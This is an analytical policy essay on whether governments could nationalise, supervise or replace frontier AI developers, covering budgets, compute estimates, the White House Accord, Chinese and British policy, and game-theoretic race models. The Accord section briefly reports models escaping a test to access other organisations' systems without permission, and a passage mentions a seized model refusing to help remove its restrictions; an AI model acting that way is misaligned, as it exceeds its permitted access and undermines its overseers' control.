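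That is an ambitious goal for science, but it isn't a plan to build AGI. The projects are mostly about using AI. Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the weapons laboratories, lead 13 of them, in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which again uses "Super Intelligence" to mean just AI, counts 297 projects in the first year.

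The Genesis budget is small by the standards of frontier AI. In April 2026 the Department of Energy asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the office that runs Genesis, mainly to support AI supercomputers at two laboratories. It planned to take the money from unspent infrastructure funds. The same request would cut the department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By July the press was calling Genesis a $5 billion programme (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Individual awards are far smaller. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that a round of new projects in October came to $159 million.

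Genesis also depends on the companies that a government AGI project would have to replace. In October, Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the mission's consortium. That is twice what the department requested for the office. The credits may have cost the companies much less than their stated value, but if the government shut those companies down, the laboratories would still have to replace the credits.

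Lockwood (2024) had expected this dependence in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He ridiculed supporters of a public alternative to commercial AI for hoping to hire "more affordable mission-driven staff" when leading AI companies pay so much. He also thought that the public sector could not manage without private partners. Genesis gives the government supercomputers, useful data and practice in working with AI companies, which would all help a larger project, but in its present form it could not replace a blocked frontier developer.

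### What a full-scale project could buy

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme show how much the United States has been willing to spend on a technical goal. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) scaled both to the modern economy. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of national income, or about $122 billion a year today. At the height of Apollo, NASA received about 0.8%, or $244 billion a year today.

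Companies already spend on this scale. Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm, quoted by Marginal Revolution (2026), say Meta is spending $125 billion on chips this year, more than Germany spends on defence.

| Programme or company | Dollars a year | Share of US national income |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo at its peak, scaled up | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Meta's chips, 2026 | $125 billion | 0.4% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled up | $122 billion | 0.4% |
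| Office running Genesis, 2027 request | $1.2 billion | 0.004% |

Altman's remark is therefore still true, but by a smaller margin than he probably had in mind. A project on Apollo's scale would spend about twice as much as Meta spends on chips, and less than the whole industry spends on AI. The government could spend more, as it did in the pandemic, but Congress would have to agree. The department's request is about a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's scaled-up budget.

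Berg and Ho also estimated how much computing such a project could do. They assumed the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware that gets 30% better value each year. Using all this hardware for 100 days, at 40% of its peak speed, would allow a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. For a second estimate, they added up the AI hardware that American companies were likely to own by the end of 2027. The total was equivalent to about 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

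Their overall estimate was 2 × 10²⁹, about 500 times the largest training run known in mid-2025 and 2,000 times the threshold in California's law. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average and about seven times as much as the largest AI data centre had in November 2026. Berg and Ho thought new gas-fired power stations could supply it, because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

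The two methods give similar answers because the companies were already on course to buy about as much hardware as an Apollo-sized budget would buy. Most of a national project's advantage would therefore come from using everyone's chips to train one model. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring forward the growth in training runs by about a year.

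A government that started in 2027 could not buy three years' worth of chips by the end of that year, but it could pool the chips that companies had already bought. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of new chips just when a government most wanted them. Developers also have to run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and extra money can't do much to speed up this work.

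China, like the United States, could pool its compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of how AGI might arrive, projects that China will keep about 12% of the world's AI compute but combine it in a single national effort. If China did so after the US government had blocked American companies, the leading AGI project might well be Chinese.

### Could a state run a company it had seized?

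A government could try to save time by taking over an existing company. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that this would work. During the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026, he listed several limits on the US government's power over AI companies in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*. He argued that the government could not nationalise the companies and then run them effectively, and that the best companies rely heavily on foreign staff, whom the shutdown order had made harder to recruit. He also said that the government needs the companies to stay in business and needs to stay ahead of China.

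Cowen thought the government would most likely take some precautions and then allow the model back, perhaps with extra safeguards, which is close to what happened. However, he gave no argument for the claim about running the companies.

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, supplies one. The writer, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues that a steel mill keeps working under a new owner because it follows a known process, whereas nobody has a reliable recipe for the next leading model. Success depends on what particular researchers know and on how well they work together. Many of the best are already rich, and California lets them move to a competitor at will.

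The essay describes a hypothetical case in which the government makes a company retrain its model. Staff stop working late and spend more effort on paperwork to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers leave, and the company has to reorganise their teams. Investors worry about political risk, so the company struggles to pay for the computing it has already ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats and closer supervision. These slow the company further, and the government ends up controlling a company that has lost its lead.

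The case is invented, and its author chose each step to show how things could go wrong. Meta offers some real evidence. It offered researchers pay packages of over $100 million, according to Garicano and Grimm, and had more computing power than almost anyone, but it still failed to catch up. This suggests that a government could not restore a damaged research team just by spending money. However, nobody coerced Meta's researchers, so its failure is weak evidence of how researchers would respond to coercion. Staff who believed their country was in danger might stay, as many physicists did on the Manhattan Project.

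*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes a takeover that would avoid some of the conflict, because the owners of a failing company might be glad to sell. But many of the best researchers might have left by then.

Curran replied to Cowen that automated researchers would remove the need for the staff. If AI systems can do AI research, a government that seizes the weights and data centres also gets most of the workforce, without the risk of resignations. jhallard's essay offers some support for this by describing a feedback loop in which better coding models help a company's programmers build the next model sooner. The essay calls this loop the company's most important advantage. A government that controlled the model and the computers could keep it going.

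Curran's point gets stronger as AGI gets closer. A government that seized a company while people still did most of the research would lose a great deal when they left. If it waited until the company had something close to AGI, it would need far fewer researchers. But the company would also be more powerful by then, and officials waiting for the ideal moment might act too late.

The staff would still matter for a while, because somebody has to decide what the automated researchers should work on and check that they do it properly. The essay also points out that a company can train refusals into a model's weights, so that the model keeps refusing certain requests after it changes hands. An automated researcher might then refuse to help with a weapon, or with removing its own restrictions. Officials would need people who knew how to retrain it, and the best qualified would be the staff of the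 company that had been taken over.

### Shutting others out without a ban

A large enough state project could end private training even if private training remained legal. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests the Defense Production Act might make this possible. Officials would use the Act's priority orders and allocation power to direct most advanced chips and cloud computing to the project. Chip factories take years to build, so nobody could quickly make up the shortage, and private developers would have to wait.

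Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest developer four or five times as much compute, which implies that it has between a fifth and a quarter of the total now. If the state project took 90% of the total, all the private developers together would be left with a tenth, at most half of what the largest one had before. A company that could get only an eighth of the chips it would otherwise have had would be three doublings behind, or 21 months at the recent rate of one doubling every seven months.

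The government might not need to use the Act. A project with $244 billion a year could outbid most companies for new chips and electricity and hire away some of their researchers.

Unlike an open ban, this approach would not require officials to define AGI or decide which experiments to forbid, and small models for ordinary uses could continue. It would also affect groups the government had never heard of, provided they needed many new chips.

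Hastings-Woodhouse notes, however, that the legal theory is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts, and that Congress would have to keep the Act in force. Priority orders apply to new supplies, so companies would keep the chips they already own unless the government also took those and paid for them. Businesses that use AI every day would object loudly if their suppliers ran short of computing power. Chinese developers with their own chips would be largely unaffected.

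The government would have to spend far more than it does now before any of this happened. At present, companies lend the government compute for Genesis.

### When another company takes over

If a government stops one company, a competitor will most likely replace it. Major advances in AI have repeatedly attracted new competitors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders started their company in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control AGI. Senior OpenAI employees then left over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic in 2021.

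More companies joined in after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of 2023, Google had released its Gemini models, Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, and Elon Musk had founded xAI. Mistral had started in France, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Schneier on Security observes that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each said that only their new organisation could be trusted with the technology, and that market incentives then changed both organisations. A government that closed one company might release hundreds of experienced researchers who believed the same about their next company.

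Stopping the leading AI company might not set the whole field back, because so far several companies have models of nearly the same quality and the lead often changes hands. It might do so if AI were a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that it is not. Some economists have warned that it may be, because training a frontier model is expensive but answering a question is cheap, and a company with more users can collect more data to improve its next model.

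A large budget does not guarantee that an incumbent could replace a blocked project, as Meta's failure to catch up shows. Amazon has done somewhat better, with its Ergo model about six months behind the leaders. The most plausible replacements are companies already at the frontier, as OpenAI was when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

A government order against one company is a poor way to prevent AGI. If the nearest competitor is two months behind and keeps its pace, the order delays AGI by about two months, or less if the blocked company's staff and customers move to that competitor. To delay it longer, the government would have to stop every company near the frontier, which would leave only its own project and foreign ones as replacements.

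Smaller countries may have only one company that could do the work. In comments published on Marginal Revolution in June 2026, Cowen considered what would happen if Mistral became Europe's counterpart to OpenAI and Anthropic. Other European countries would depend on France, and France would depend on a single private company with considerable influence over its politics and foreign policy. The French government would have a strong reason to control Mistral, but blocking it would leave France dependent on foreigners again.

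### When a public and a private project raced

The sequencing of the human genome is an example of a government programme and a company pursuing the same goal. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to spend about $3 billion over 15 years. Its scientists mapped the genome in large pieces and then read each piece. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would finish in three years for about a tenth of the money. Celera planned to break the whole genome into millions of small fragments, read them with automated machines, and fit them together by computer.

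The public project kept going and moved its target for the finished sequence from 2005 to 2003. It also added an earlier goal of a rough draft, which it then brought forward to 2000. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, greatly increased its funding for the British part of the work. On 26 June 2000 the leaders of both projects stood beside President Clinton at the White House to announce their drafts together. The public project completed its sequence in April 2003.

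Celera's entry made the public scientists work faster. They also helped Celera by posting their data online within a day, which let Celera combine it with its own. A government AGI project could speed up private ones in the same way if it published its methods, although it would more likely keep them secret. Private developers would also have good reason to hurry if they thought a state project might soon take their chips.

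The government was eight years into its genome project when Celera arrived, whereas a government AGI project would start behind the companies and would probably try to absorb them. The genome was also much easier to share than AGI would be, because both teams could publish it and neither had to fear what the other would do with it. If two AGI projects finished at about the same time, each might worry that the other would use its system first.

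## Supervision without ownership in the United States, China and Britain

A government that doubts it could replace a frontier developer, or run one it had seized, can leave development to companies and supervise them. Officials watch the work, set terms for it and keep enough power to step in. In late 2026 the United States, China and Britain all take some version of this approach. None of them appears to require a licence to train a frontier model, so their approaches differ mainly in what officials learn about a project and what they could do in response.

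### What the White House Accord promises

The Accord of 29 September 2026 is two pages long, and one of those pages holds the signatures. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of the text, each company promises four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
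2. an internal team that checks that these controls work and that problems get fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports.

The clause about hacking follows embarrassing disclosures by three of the six signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

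Under the Accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer with lax standards could therefore pass its audit. The Accord does not limit how powerful a model may become or let an auditor stop a training run.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, although it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while David Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. A company that openly withdrew from the Accord would probably break no law, though it might be liable for deceiving its customers or investors if it falsely claimed to have an auditor. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, never signed the Accord.

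### Deadlines, and a task force to watch them

The White House has set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

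*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and bypassed safeguards. The task force told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

On 3 December the task force and the six signatories agreed on dates. By 31 December the companies are to form safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for their technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's softer wording on board oversight, that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January, when the minimum standards are also due. The task force should therefore know whether the companies met their commitments shortly before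 its own time runs out.

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), published on 6 June, describes an executive order that invited companies to show officials their most capable models early but gave officials no authority to block a launch. The government has no penalty for companies that promise to do this and then don't. It would have to use other powers, as it did on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export law against two models that Anthropic had already launched. The possibility of such action gives companies some reason to keep a voluntary promise, even though nobody can enforce it.

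### Amodei's proposal for a power to block releases

In June, Amodei had asked for a stronger system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until they pass safety tests. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. The law would limit this power to the four risks and include safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

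Such a law might have given that month's dispute better evidence. The Commerce Department acted on a cybersecurity concern, one of Amodei's four risks, but its letter gave no details, and the public saw only Anthropic's own tests of the flaw. An outside tester could have established whether Fable was any more dangerous than the models already on sale.

Amodei runs a company that can easily afford such tests, and he acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that suit it. A computing threshold would exempt the smallest developers but not a mid-sized competitor trying to catch up. He says that AI may soon look less like aircraft and more like weaponisable nuclear material, and that governments may then need harsher measures. He therefore accepts part of the argument for taking AGI out of private hands, but thinks that step is premature.

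The June proposal would do little to stop a company that built AGI and used it only for its own research, because the power to block applies to deployment. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that comes closer to addressing this problem. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace of development overall. The evaluators would give the public some warning of unreleased systems. The speed limit would restrict how a company could use its own model internally, which no federal rule does now.

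### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is certainly a real sacrifice, since it equals nearly half of the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the leaders in early December.

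The delay affects the whole field much less, because Anthropic's competitors keep working while it waits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

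In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost too small to discuss. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total a year to a year and a half. Even these totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

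Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If he is right, even strict American supervision could not make AGI safe without China's help.

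### China's controls, and whom they help

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

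In June, the US Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using models that stayed on Anthropic's servers. The Chinese draft would do almost the reverse, controlling the movement of the technology itself but not its remote use.

How China treats open-source exports could greatly affect small groups in other countries. They can keep the Chinese weights they already have, but even a simplified licence lets officials refuse the next release. If Beijing began refusing, these groups would have to rely on American open-weight models, the best of which was about three months further behind in December.

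Since August 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules exempt research and development of services not offered to the public, so they would not by themselves stop a company from training an AGI for internal use.

The Chinese state also holds small but influential stakes in companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, along with a seat on its board. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI-agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore. The review suggests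 that moving abroad does not guarantee a company freedom from its home government's control.

Several of these measures also help Chinese developers, or at least the industry as a whole:

| Measure | How it binds developers | How it can help them |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public services | They need official approval before launch | Approval lowers the risk of a sudden ban |
| State shareholdings | Officials gain a voice on the board | The company gains a politically powerful partner |
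| Travel advice | Staff have fewer contacts abroad | Foreign competitors find it harder to recruit them |
| Reviews of foreign takeovers | Founders may be unable to sell | Talent and technology stay in the country |
| Export controls | Some overseas projects need a licence | Foreign competitors find it harder to obtain their methods |

A founder who hoped to sell to an American company would not feel helped, but the combination appeals to the state because the state can influence companies while they still pay most of the cost of competing.

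### Britain puts international principles first

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

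In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated British AI bill. Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for this order. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and the other leading developers are American or Chinese. A strict British law could affect DeepMind's London staff and products sold in Britain, but it could not stop anyone from building AGI in the United States or China. Principles that both countries accepted would reach much further.

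This order also has a drawback. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken or block the text, and any text they did accept would not bind companies until governments wrote it into law. Britain might reach the end of 2027 with a declaration and no statute. A domestic bill need not wait for the compact, and it could at least give officials a legal right to information from DeepMind. The United States and China have shown some interest in cooperating. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though reporting incidents is much easier than agreeing on limits.

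### Bostrom's case for broad private ownership

Nick Bostrom once expected states to promptly nationalise a promising superintelligence project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) argues that it would be better if they did not, and describes how to make nationalisation less likely. In the paper's model, one or more companies build AGI under government rules, and people and governments worldwide buy their shares.

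In Bostrom's main example, an American company sells several classes of shares. Foreign governments, including US rivals, may buy them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government can still block unsafe products, halt development until the company meets safety standards, and vet its technical staff. But it promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it, or force foreign shareholders to sell. Ideally, laws and treaties would contain these promises, and the company would put some of its data centres in other countries so that no single government could easily seize everything.

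Bostrom's model is meant to give shareholders an interest in preserving it. Powerful people who own shares would lose money if the government confiscated the company, so they have a reason to defend its property rights. A foreign government that owns shares can expect some of the profits and a vote, so it has a little less reason to race or to sabotage the project. Bostrom also thinks familiar property law is more likely to hold up under strain than an institution invented for AGI.

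Bostrom argues that the result would be fairer to the world than an American national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared a national project equally and nobody else had any part of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that share ownership worldwide is slightly less unequal, with a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92.

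That comparison is weaker for control than for money. Bostrom gives an example in which different classes of shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders seldom give up control willingly. A poor American can vote in a national election but would have hardly any say in a company as a small shareholder.

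Much of the model already exists, which is a practical advantage. Bostrom thought in 2025 that the AI industry roughly approximated it, and the industry has since moved closer. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, and the Accord's auditors and board committees resemble the stronger company governance that Bostrom recommends. The missing part is the government's promise not to expropriate AI companies. In 2026 American politicians were instead discussing public stakes in them.

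### Would the assurances survive a crisis?

Congress can repeal a law, and a president's pledge does not bind the next president. Biden's order requiring reports of large training runs lasted about 15 months before Trump revoked it. Governments also abandon treaties, although doing so is harder.

A government can also badly harm a company without breaking any of the promises Bostrom lists. The June order took none of Anthropic's property, but it shut off the company's two newest models within hours. Bostrom wants the government to keep the power to halt development for safety reasons, and officials could use that power to extract whatever they wanted from a company. But if his model removed that power, nobody could stop a company that was about to do something catastrophic.

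Foreign shareholders would have even less protection. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Chinese officials would have to expect similar treatment for any shares they held in an American AGI company, probably during the crisis in which the shares mattered most. Bostrom concedes that rivals may pursue their own projects even if they own shares. He thinks shareholding might make those projects smaller or less urgent, and could conceivably persuade rivals to step back, for instance if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing put humanity's survival at extreme risk.

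Data centres abroad would give other governments something to seize if Washington broke its word. They would also give spies more places to look for the weights. The American government would have to approve the chip exports, and it would be unlikely to do so for a system it considered vital to its defence.

Bostrom recognises that AGI companies would be a more tempting target for nationalisation than arms manufacturers, which avoid it partly by hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts. An AGI company might make enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for the loss of their own jobs. Broad ownership is a sensible answer to that pressure, because a campaign for nationalisation takes time, and millions of shareholders and their pension funds could oppose it. It offers much less protection if officials decide within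 days that a company's new system threatens the country.

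## Formal models of the race and what state involvement changes in them

If the US government took over AGI development, the main race would no longer be among American companies but between the United States and China. Simple mathematical models of such races leave out most differences between companies and governments, but they help show which of those differences would affect safety.

### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

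In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

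A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but that might tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team has to go just below *s* − Δ to win, and its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two options are equally good when:

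*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, because at any higher level the second team would do better by overtaking. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe, because the second team would have to be so reckless to win that it would rather lose.

### What state control does to the lead and the enmity

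State control could change both numbers. The examples below use invented values.

| Who is racing | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 67% |
| States with a large lead between them | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| States with a smaller lead between them | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

State control reduces the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than the enmity. In the second row, the states dislike each other much more than the companies do, but their race is safer because the lead is four times as large and the enmity less than three times as large. In the third row, the lead has only doubled, and the race is more dangerous than the one between companies. With an enmity of 0.8, the states would need a lead of about 0.27 for their race to be as safe as the companies' race.

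A government could widen the leading developer's lead by merging its own country's AI companies, because the closest competitor would then be foreign. In the United States, the leader's domestic rivals are often weeks behind, while Chinese developers are about three months behind. Pooling the companies' chips might widen the lead further, but a takeover that drove away researchers would shrink it.

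State involvement would probably raise enmity, because a government may see a rival's victory as a threat to its country's independence. A company that loses the race may still have a business, and AI researchers often move between companies. Enmity between companies isn't always low, though, since the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic thought that only their own organisation could be trusted with AGI. Governments can also try to reduce enmity by sharing the gains, roughly as Bostrom's plan to sell shares to foreign governments would.

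In this model, a lead of 0.1 means that a rival could catch up by giving up a tenth of the full range of precautions. Nobody has measured how much time that saves, so nobody knows how to convert a three-month lead into the model's units. The formula can therefore show the direction of an effect, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance decides each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than recklessness. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

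| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability, which is a reason to merge projects. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

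The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners than one that knows nothing about its position. But knowing every team's capability isn't always riskier than knowing only one's own. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

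Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the results above, which might suggest that a government should keep its AGI project secret. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. That risk does not fall as the firm's lead over safety research grows.

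If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high, the stable outcome is pacing, in which the leader slows down so that safety research can keep up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Slowing to that speed lowers their growth by 10 percentage points, so both are better off pacing if racing carries the equivalent of more than a 10% chance of disaster each year, though they may still race if each expects the other to.

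Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model. A firm that can hide its newest system for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from breaking away. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams set their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterward, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the situation in 2026, when companies watch each other and adjust their plans. It supports Amodei's proposal to let outside evaluators see unreleased AI models, at least if competitors also learn what the evaluators find. A secret national project would make the problem worse. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

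### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a race between states is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will.

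The first table shows a trust dilemma with Katzke and Futerman's numbers. Each cell lists the United States' payoff first and China's second.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. Raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma:

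| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. They end up with 1 each, although both could have had 10.

The disagreement is therefore about how much a state would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think it would gain little, even on the racers' usual assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If it would, rivals might attack the project before it was finished. An advantage that large would also probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the system could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones, so an American victory might end the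 democracy it was supposed to protect.

In a trust dilemma, neither side needs to be certain that the other will hold back. With the numbers in the first table, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

This result depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only country that holds back. Katzke and Futerman's table makes that outcome only one point worse than a race. If it were 41 points worse, with a payoff of −40, the United States would need to be about 84% sure that China would hold back too. They can reply that a race might end in war or extinction, which is about as bad as defeat. But a government that thought it would probably survive a race would want much better inspections than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

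They also give an example in which a state would race. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. A government that cared only about its own survival would build it. In a trust dilemma, the two sides can avoid racing only if each has some evidence that the other is holding back.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma instead. In the model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Slowing down for safety always lowers this number, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would harm both countries. The argument is that leaders will worry more about the immediate threat of defeat than about losing control of AI later. That may well describe some leaders,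 but it assumes the point that Katzke and Futerman dispute.

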